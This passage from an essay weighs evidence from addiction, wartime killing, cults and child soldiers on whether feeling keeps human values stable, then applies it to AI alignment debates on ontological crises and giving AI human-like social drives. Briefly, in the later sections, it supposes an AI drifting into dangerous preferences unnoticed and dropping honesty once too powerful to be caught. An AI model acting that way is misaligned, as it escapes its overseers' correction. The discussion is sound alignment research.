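Surveys have the opposite bias, because they miss people who have died. *Remission from Alcohol Use Disorder among Males in the Lundby Cohort* followed 312 Swedish men with drinking problems for up to fifty years. Only 64 recovered, and 160 died. *Addiction as a brain disease revised* adds that interviews do not diagnose past dependence very reliably. A person who never quite met the criteria may appear in a survey as someone who recovered. The survey figures also leave out heroin. Long follow-ups of heroin patients give a mixed picture. In *Patterns and Predictors of Heroin Use, Remission, and Psychiatric Health*, the proportion of an Australian group who had used heroin in the past month fell from 98.7 to 24.4 percent over 18 to 20 years, with almost all of the decline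 in the first 11 years.

Someone in remission may relapse, but the risk falls with time. Among drug users in Edinburgh, the risk of returning to injecting after more than two years without it was a tenth of what it had been at the start, according to *Factors affecting repeated cessations of injecting drug use and relapses*.

### The reasons people give for quitting

Former addicts often say they stopped because they wanted to be better parents, make their own parents proud or stop embarrassing their families. Heyman also lists money worries, fear of the courts and being tired of the trouble an illegal habit brings. Unmarried people stay addicted longer. Only 16 percent of the dependent people in the American survey were in treatment, even counting self-help groups, so most of those who stop must do so without professional help.

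Some people stop using drugs mainly for reasons other than family. When researchers asked patients at a clinic in Iran for their most important reason for stopping, 34 percent said they were tired of drugs, 21 percent gave reasons to do with work and 17 percent named their family (*Patterns of drug use among a sample of drug users*). People give these explanations afterwards, and stopping for one's children is a more attractive explanation than running out of money.

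Interviews with 18 drug users in Changsha, China, show both the strength and the limits of family responsibility as a motive for staying off drugs. In *From Abstinence to Relapse*, 13 of the 18 named it as their main reason for abstaining. One had stayed off drugs for five years, with the help of methadone, to look after their mother. Another, who was divorced, had abstained for a young son and said, "He is my life." But they had all gone back to drugs, and the researchers interviewed them in a compulsory rehabilitation centre.

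There is no reason to doubt that the divorced parent loved the boy. If so, the parent kept an old value through years of addiction, and at times it was strong enough to stop the drug use, though not for good. Most addicts who quit for their families had presumably cared about them for years, so something else must have changed, such as a child becoming old enough to notice or a wife threatening to leave.

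### Distress after killing

Killing can't be undone, whereas an addict who stops can hope to repair some of the damage. The psychologist Rachel MacNair argued in 2002 that killing can itself cause post-traumatic stress, a condition usually associated with victims. In a large US government survey of Vietnam veterans, she found more severe symptoms among men who said they had killed than among those who had not. The men who had killed were especially prone to unwanted images of the event, nightmares and outbursts of anger. Some killers dream that their victims are asking why they did it, which seems to reflect guilt more than fear.

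Soldiers who have killed have usually also been in more danger, so the psychologist Shira Maguen and her colleagues tried to separate the effects of killing from those of danger. Their 2010 study covered 2,797 American soldiers whom an army medical centre had screened after their return from Iraq. Forty percent said they had killed someone or been responsible for a killing. Even after the researchers allowed for how much combat each soldier had seen, those who had killed reported more symptoms of post-traumatic stress, more alcohol abuse, more anger and more relationship problems.

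These symptoms don't include guilt as such. In 2009 the psychologist Brett Litz and his colleagues proposed a narrower idea, moral injury, for the lasting harm people suffer when they do, witness or fail to prevent something that violates their deepest moral beliefs. When Blair Wisco and colleagues later asked 564 American combat veterans about it, about 11 percent were troubled by something they had done and 26 percent by what others had done. A much larger share of soldiers than that 11 percent seem to have killed someone in Iraq, though that finding comes from a survey of different people. Most of those who killed probably thought it was justified, and it may have been if they shot at armed men who were shooting at them.

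People who took part in massacres do not seem to suffer more than soldiers do, which suggests that guilt does not follow reliably from the wrong a person has done. About fifteen years after the Rwandan genocide, Susanne Schaal and colleagues interviewed 269 prisoners accused or convicted of taking part in it, and 114 survivors. About 14 percent of the prisoners had post-traumatic stress disorder, compared with 46 percent of the survivors. Roland Weierstall and colleagues found that, among the same prisoners, those who had enjoyed violence were less likely to develop symptoms from the terrible things they had been through.

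Fritz Bauer, the prosecutor behind the Auschwitz trial in Frankfurt in the 1960s, complained that none of the defendants had said a human word to the survivors who testified. Their lawyers probably advised against it, since an apology would have been a confession. But Anwar Congo, who had no trial to fear, boasted about his killings for decades before he retched on a rooftop in front of a film crew.

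### Guilt after a defeat

When a perpetrator does express remorse, his old feeling may have come back, or he may be influenced by living among people who condemn what he did. The policeman from Battalion 101 who took years to consider that he had done wrong may finally have been responding to the revulsion he had felt in the forest. But in the 1960s he was living in a country where prosecutors called the 1942 shootings of Jews murder. He may equally have learned a new rule from newspapers and trials, as he had once learned another from his officers. We can't tell which from his own memory, because once he accepts the new rule he is likely to remember having felt uneasy all along.

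People may also express remorse because it benefits them. Rwanda's local courts gave shorter sentences to prisoners who confessed and apologised, so a killer had good reason to do both even if he felt no remorse.

Many Germans did not turn against Nazism soon after Germany's defeat, which suggests that the end of the pressure is not enough to bring the old feeling back. American occupation officials regularly polled Germans in their zone between 1945 and 1949, and about half of those who answered said that National Socialism had been a good idea badly carried out. The respondents were ordinary citizens, not killers, and by then some may have resented the occupation more than they admired Hitler. But most Germans condemned the regime outright only much later, with the help of a generation who had not fought in the war.

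Guilt is better evidence of an old feeling when the killer's own side still approves of what he did. The army had ordered the soldiers Maguen studied to fight, and gave them medals for it. Many Americans opposed the war, but few blamed the men who fought in it, so the soldiers' distress is hard to explain as a response to a new public morality. In Indonesia, the killers of the 1960s stayed in power and taught schoolchildren that they had saved the country, so any man who felt guilty did so while hearing only approval. Some reportedly went mad or drank heavily, but nobody has counted them.

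### Why people leave armed groups

Members can also leave while their group is still fighting. *Why They Leave* (2017), by the political scientist Mary Beth Altier and her colleagues, draws on 87 autobiographies by former members of terrorist groups. The former members more often gave a large role to things that pushed them out of the group than to things that pulled them away, such as a job or a marriage. They were disillusioned with the group's strategy or actions, disagreed with its leaders or other members, disliked their daily tasks, or were worn out. Fewer said they left because they had stopped believing in the cause.

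Many of these people left out of boredom or anger at their comrades, but those are not the feelings that are supposed to hold values in place. A man who leaves because he thinks his commander is incompetent may still believe the bombing was right. Disillusionment with the group's actions is harder to classify, because it can mean that someone thinks an attack was bad publicity or that he cannot stop thinking about the people it killed.

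Sean O'Callaghan, a former member of the Irish Republican Army, described the second kind of reaction in his memoir. He had already taken part in two killings when he heard that a policewoman had died in an explosion. A comrade said he hoped she was pregnant, so that they would get two for the price of one. O'Callaghan wrote that the remark sickened him and turned him against the organisation. He left, and later rejoined to inform for the Irish police. If his account is true, his revulsion went through all four steps while he was still surrounded by people who thought differently. But he was explaining his own decision to inform, and former comrades have called him a liar.

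Autobiographies are an unrepresentative sample. People who write them tend to be articulate and to have a reputation to repair, and those who never left rarely explain why. Barker's figures for the Unification Church are a better guide to how many people leave. Most recruits left within two years, but the figures do not show how many of them had changed their minds. Most of the American prisoners who chose to live in China after the Korean War also eventually left, some because life there had disappointed them.

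### Children who came home

Former child soldiers are a harder test than adult recruits, because many had little time to form values before an armed group took them. The psychologist Theresa Betancourt has followed young people from Sierra Leone since 2002, when the civil war there ended. In one of her early studies, covering 156 former child soldiers over about two years, those who had wounded or killed someone became more hostile. But those whose communities came to accept them grew less depressed and more confident, and were more inclined to help others, however much violence they had been through. Those who stayed in school were also more helpful.

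This suggests that other people's acceptance helped bring them back. It could also work the other way round, since neighbours find it easier to accept a boy who is already polite and willing to help. Following people over time doesn't always show which change caused the other.

Blattman and Annan had a better comparison in northern Uganda. The Lord's Resistance Army raided homes at night and took whichever boys it found, so among boys of the same age and village, abduction was largely a matter of luck. The boys it missed therefore show roughly how the others would have turned out. The abducted boys lost almost a year of schooling on average, and as young men they earned about a third less. Serious psychological distress was mostly confined to those who had experienced the worst violence, whether or not they had been fighters. There was little sign that abduction had made them more aggressive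 in general, and former abductees were more likely to vote.

Nearly all of them said their families had welcomed them back, despite their commanders' warnings. Months or years of forced violence do not seem to have caused a lasting change in most of these boys' values, though the most loyal may never have come home. We cannot tell whether the boys kept their old values throughout or recovered them at home, because the survey did not ask what their values had been in captivity.

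### Separating feeling from surroundings

People returned to their earlier values fastest and most completely when their surroundings changed most completely. The soldiers gave up heroin around the time they flew home, and most of the abducted boys who escaped never fought again. Cocaine users, most of whom stayed in the same country with the same dealers, typically took four years to stop. Smokers, who can buy cigarettes almost anywhere, typically took thirty. Remorse for killing came most slowly and least reliably, and many perpetrators apparently never felt it. The differences between those who moved and those who stayed are larger than we would expect if feeling alone brought people back.

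Feeling still seems to have some effect. It is the most likely explanation for why some soldiers suffer over killings their country approved of, and why some addicts stop for a child while heroin is still on sale outside. Their surroundings had changed little or encouraged the opposite. But the soldiers who killed and the addicts who had children were not chosen at random, so other differences between them and their peers might explain part of the result.

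Experiments in Liberia come closer to separating the causes. After the civil war, Blattman and Annan studied former fighters who were mining illegally or occupying rubber plantations. A lottery decided which of them would be offered training in farming, with tools, supplies and some counselling. More than a year later, the men who took up the offer spent less time on illegal work and showed less interest in fighting as mercenaries in neighbouring Côte d'Ivoire. Those still expecting a cash payment cut back the most. The prospect of losing that payment could explain this without any change in their values.

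Blattman, the economist Julian Jamison and the psychologist Margaret Sheridan then worked with 999 men in the capital, Monrovia, many of whom lived by theft or selling drugs. They randomly offered the men eight weeks of group therapy, a $200 grant, both or neither. The therapy encouraged the men to control their impulses and to see themselves as ordinary members of society. Therapy or money alone reduced crime and violence at first, but the effect faded within a year. The effect lasted among men who received the therapy and then the money. Ten years later, they were still about half as likely as the others to rob people or sell drugs.

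The men stayed in the same city, so a change of place cannot explain the result. The researchers think the money gave them time to practise a new way of life before they had to earn a living again. The therapy focused more on self-control and self-image than on pity for the people they had robbed, so the experiment does not show whether concern they once had for others helped them change.

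## What the cases imply for arguments about AI goals

The men in Monrovia changed how they lived, but not their beliefs about what the world is made of. Some people who worry about advanced AI ask what would happen to a system's goals if its beliefs about this did change. An AI might discover that the things its designers told it to care about do not exist in the form the designers imagined, and it would then have to work out what its goal had meant.

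An optimist can reply that humans have been through such changes and still care about much the same things. The claim about affective anchors comes in as an answer to the optimist:

1. Humans kept recognisable values through revolutions in their picture of the world, such as the discovery that they descend from other animals.
2. Feeling and reward made this possible.
3. An AI may lack such feelings.
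4. So the human record says little about how an AI would reinterpret its goals.

The evidence about killers, converts and addicts mostly concerns the claim that feeling holds human values in place. But it is also doubtful whether humans have been through the kind of change that the argument about AI goals concerns.

### Goals that no longer fit the world

Peter de Blanc posed the problem for machines in 2011. Colthurst (2013) describes it as the plight of a robot that used to think one set of states described the universe, and wakes up to find that another set describes it better. The robot has a utility function, a rule that gives each state a number for how good it is, but the rule covers only the old states. One solution is to translate each new state into an old one and use the old number:

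U′(x) = U(φ(x))

Here x is a state in the new picture, φ translates it into the old picture, and U is the old utility function.

Suppose the robot thinks a corridor consists of three rooms, worth 0, 1 and 2. It then learns that position is a distance in metres, and that each room is ten metres long. Under the translated goal, being at 9.9 metres is worth 0 and being at 10.1 metres is worth 1, although the robot has barely moved. Colthurst objected to jumps like this. A reader replied that φ can give probabilities, so a point near the boundary might count as 60 percent the first room and 40 percent the second, which would make it worth 0.4. The old goal doesn't determine which version is right, because it assigned values only to whole rooms.

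Wei Dai, a computer engineer, applied the problem to people in his essay *Ontological Crisis in Humans* (2012). People's values concern things like pain, friends and selves, but physics describes particles, and nobody knows exactly which arrangements of particles count as pain. Dai thinks people avoid this problem by keeping their everyday picture of the world, and the values that go with it, and using physics only when they need it. For example, a doctor who knows how nerves work still sees her patient as someone in pain.

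If Dai is right, human values survived modern physics because people kept using the everyday picture of the world that those values were about. Feeling may be one reason they kept it, since it is hard to think of a screaming child as a cloud of particles. But the everyday picture is also useful for finding food and keeping appointments, so people might have kept it even without the feeling.

The *ontological crisis* entry on LessWrong, a web forum that hosts much of this debate, gives loss of faith in God as a clear human example. It says the believer's goals may suddenly become obsolete, so that he has to rebuild his preferences. In a passage quoted in *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives* (2026) by the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes, Dai disagrees, arguing that a world of selves, other people and matter is not very different from the same world with gods in it.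 One reader objected that a person who derives every duty from God's will would have no duties left after losing faith. Dai doubted that anyone's values work like that.

The research on conversion gives Dai some support. The Chinese Christians Hui studied did not come to care more or less about the people close to them. However, most were not new converts, and losing a faith may be harder than having one.

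An AI might fare worse. A related entry on the Alignment Forum, a site for AI safety research, suggests that an AI in such a crisis could lose all ability to understand the world, which would make it harmless. It could also change its preferences in dangerous ways, and its designers might not notice until something went wrong.

### Learned concepts and innate drives

Whether feeling could have kept human values steady depends partly on how those values arise. Beren Millidge, who has studied both neuroscience and machine learning, thinks they are mainly concepts that people learn from language and culture, only loosely connected to innate drives. In his account, the brain builds a model of the world by predicting what it will see and hear, much as a language model learns to predict text. Concepts such as fairness and honour become prominent in this model because people talk about them often.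 Praise and punishment then give the concepts good or bad associations.

These associations spread to other ideas that often occur alongside them, even without a logical connection. Millidge thinks most propaganda works this way. He also thinks innate drives such as hunger guide people most when they have unmet needs. People who are safe and well fed get few strong signals from these drives, so they look to their culture for what they should do. Millidge calls much of this highly speculative.

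Byrnes thinks moral motives grow out of innate social drives, which act as rewards inside the brain. He describes four, which depend on whether a person regards someone else as a friend or an enemy:

| | A friend | An enemy |
|---|---|---|
| The other person's feelings in general | Sympathy Reward: it feels good when they are happy and bad when they suffer | Schadenfreude Reward: it feels good when they suffer |
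| The other person's feelings about oneself | Approval Reward: it feels good when they like or admire one | Provocation Reward: it feels good to pick a fight with them |

Approval Reward can work when nobody is watching, because people imagine how someone they admire would see them. Byrnes thinks pride and a sense of one's own character develop from this. In *Symbol grounding & human social instincts*, he suggests that people quickly and involuntarily feel a trace of what someone else is feeling, and that this can lead to kindness, envy or pleasure at a rival's misfortune. A person who shares a sufferer's distress may help him or ignore him.

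Byrnes accepts that culture matters, but thinks people absorb it, especially from those they admire, because their innate drives make them want to. He also thinks every ideology draws on motives people already have, such as compassion, spite or righteous indignation. On his account, a cruel doctrine succeeds by directing existing drives at new targets, whereas on Millidge's it can succeed by changing what people associate with a word.

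### Testing the accounts on atrocity, loyalty and addiction

Both theories have implications for genocide and heroin addiction, though neither was written to explain them. If Millidge is right, people who absorb years of propaganda against a group should find it easier to accept killing its members. Most of the policemen at Józefów were apparently horrified by the killing even after nine years under the Nazis, but they may have been applying concepts they had learned before Hitler came to power.

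The policemen's horror at the shootings is easier to explain on Byrnes's account. He thinks innate reactions to people rely on cues such as faces and voices. The policemen saw and heard these cues when they shot people at close range, but much less when they cordoned off a deportation, which would explain why the deportations troubled them less. The finding that football supporters' reward regions responded to a rival's pain also fits Schadenfreude Reward.

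But Byrnes's account can fit almost any reaction, whether a policeman pities his victim, enjoys hurting him or looks away. To predict what a particular man will feel, we would need to know beforehand whom he regards as an enemy and how unpleasant he would find it to pay attention. Millidge can better explain who becomes an enemy, because no innate drive singles out Jews or Tutsi.

Byrnes's theory implies that, in group loyalty, people will follow those whose approval they want, and that their beliefs will often change to match later. Lofland and Stark's converts roughly fit this pattern. The student who left for his wife's sake still thought the group's message was probably true, so the concepts he had learned did not determine whether he stayed. If such concepts were the main thing keeping members in the group, children raised in the Unification Church should have been the least likely to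 leave, yet a large majority of the first group to grow up in it have left. Millidge could reply that these children also heard other ideas from schoolmates and television.

German opinion after 1945 fits Millidge better. The regime that had rewarded people for being Nazis was gone, but many Germans still defended its ideas to American pollsters. Their neighbours may still have approved of these views, so approval could be part of the explanation.

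The hunger strikes are a problem for Millidge's claim that cultural roles tend to collapse when they endanger basic needs. Ten men at the Maze starved to death in a role that their movement had taught them to honour. Byrnes can cite their pride and their loyalty to dead friends as an explanation.

In Millidge's account, addicts can keep the values they profess while simpler learning from rewards drives them to the drug. This fits the fact that many smokers say they want to stop. Byrnes describes how a pleasure could become a value. In his example, Bob loves wine, so he comes to admire other people who love it, and then takes pride in being a connoisseur himself. A drug user could become a willing addict in the same way. Most smokers apparently do not, perhaps because the process Byrnes describes starts with enjoyment, and in addiction the craving can grow while the enjoyment does not.

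The evidence suggests that Millidge and Byrnes are each partly right. People learn who their enemies are and what duty requires, and much of their motivation to act on those ideas comes from innate drives. Feeling can draw people to new values as well as hold them to old ones, so the claim that it kept human values steady is too simple.

A weaker version of the claim may still be true. A person's values can drift a long way, but their children are born with roughly the same drives as earlier generations and have to be persuaded anew. This could keep human values within a recognisable range over centuries, even if feeling often fails to restrain a particular person. If AI systems trained their own successors, those successors would not return to a similar starting point unless someone designed the process that way.

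### What an AI might lack

*Human Values Are Contingent*, part of the online supplement to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), argues that empathy is a lucky accident of how primates evolved. Our ancestors needed to predict one another, and because their brains were alike, they could use their own brains as models of each other's. Modelling someone else's feelings led them to feel something similar themselves, which is why people wince when someone else drops a rock on his toe. An AI has no human body and does not start with a humanlike brain, so it has to learn about human pain without using itself as a model. It could presumably learn to predict pain very well without minding it.

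The supplement adds that kindness towards all people also depended on culture, and credits Christian universalism with a large part in ending slavery. Newton's years as a slave captain after his conversion show that the belief was not enough by itself. But if kindness to strangers required both empathy and a particular religious history, an AI would lack that history as well as the feelings. It would also be harder to argue that feeling keeps human values on course.

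Millidge is more hopeful, since he expects an AI that learns from human writing to form humanlike concepts of value, much as humans do. The difficulty is then to train the system to act on these concepts, even when other people or its own planning push against them. Byrnes also thinks today's language models behave acceptably mainly because they imitate people, but he expects later systems to rely on imitation much less.

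### Giving an AI human feelings

If feelings only weakly hold human values in place, their absence is a less important difference between an AI and a person. Law, habit, argument and good company also help people stay decent, and an AI might have some equivalent of these. This is mildly reassuring about AIs without feelings, but it also means that giving an AI feelings would do less to make it safe.

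Byrnes is working on a plan of this kind, which would give a future AI something like Sympathy Reward and Approval Reward and leave out the two drives aimed at enemies, perhaps by having the system treat everyone as a friend. Sympathy alone would not be enough, because a powerful system that only wanted people to feel good might strap them to tables and drug them. In the version he likes best, the AI takes pride in finding out the truth and telling people. He expects even this to fail, but thinks the alternatives he knows of are worse.

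The human cases suggest that removing spite would solve only part of the problem. Byrnes would keep the wish for approval, which seems to have helped turn many of the men at Józefów into killers. He points out, though, that engineers, unlike parents of teenagers, could choose whose approval an AI wants.

Byrnes also worries that honesty and helpfulness may depend on a small chance of getting caught, and could vanish in a system too powerful to catch. Some of Milgram's participants and some Rwandan killers behaved better when nobody was watching. Being watched can therefore suppress kindness as well as cruelty, depending on who is watching.

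Engineers might also keep an AI's reactions from fading, as the policemen's did, by fixing them at a certain point in training. *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires* warns that if updates are limited in this way, what the system ends up wanting may depend on the order in which it learned things, and its old concepts may not extend to new situations. Byrnes now presents this as a dilemma. If the reactions keep changing in response to people's judgements of good and bad, new technology will eventually create situations where those judgements miss what people intended. If the reactions stop changing, they may lose their meaning as the system's picture of the world changes. Huck Finn, for example, would have gone on feeling sorry for slave-owners if someone had fixed his sympathies when he was a boy.

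### Which cases involve a new picture of the world

Most of the cases are open to the objection that nobody in them learned something that changed what a goal meant. Milgram's participants learned nothing that changed what "hurting someone" meant, and the Parkinson's patients who began to gamble did so because their tablets changed their urges directly, not because they saw reality differently. These cases show that people can obey an order despite their feelings, and that a change in the reward system can redirect what a person does. That matters for whether an AI with feelings would act on them under pressure, but it does not tell us how an agent would reinterpret a goal.

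Conversion and ideology are more relevant. A Rwandan who believed the radio came to see his neighbours as conspirators, and a convert may think that God is watching him. These beliefs can change whom a person trusts, fears or obeys. But he still thinks the world contains people who can suffer, keep promises and die, so the change is much milder than what happened to de Blanc's robot.

The argument's conclusion is therefore more plausible than the reasons given for it. The human record does provide little evidence about how an AI would reinterpret its goals, but mainly because people have seldom had to reinterpret theirs. It would provide little evidence even if the AI had every human feeling.

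A few philosophical questions come closer. When people learn that their decisions are physical processes, some deny it, some revise their idea of free will and others give it up. Copying a human mind, if it were possible, would present a harder case. A person who believes in equality would have to decide whether a thousand copies of one voter should get a thousand votes. He might feel sympathy for every copy and still not know how many votes they should have.
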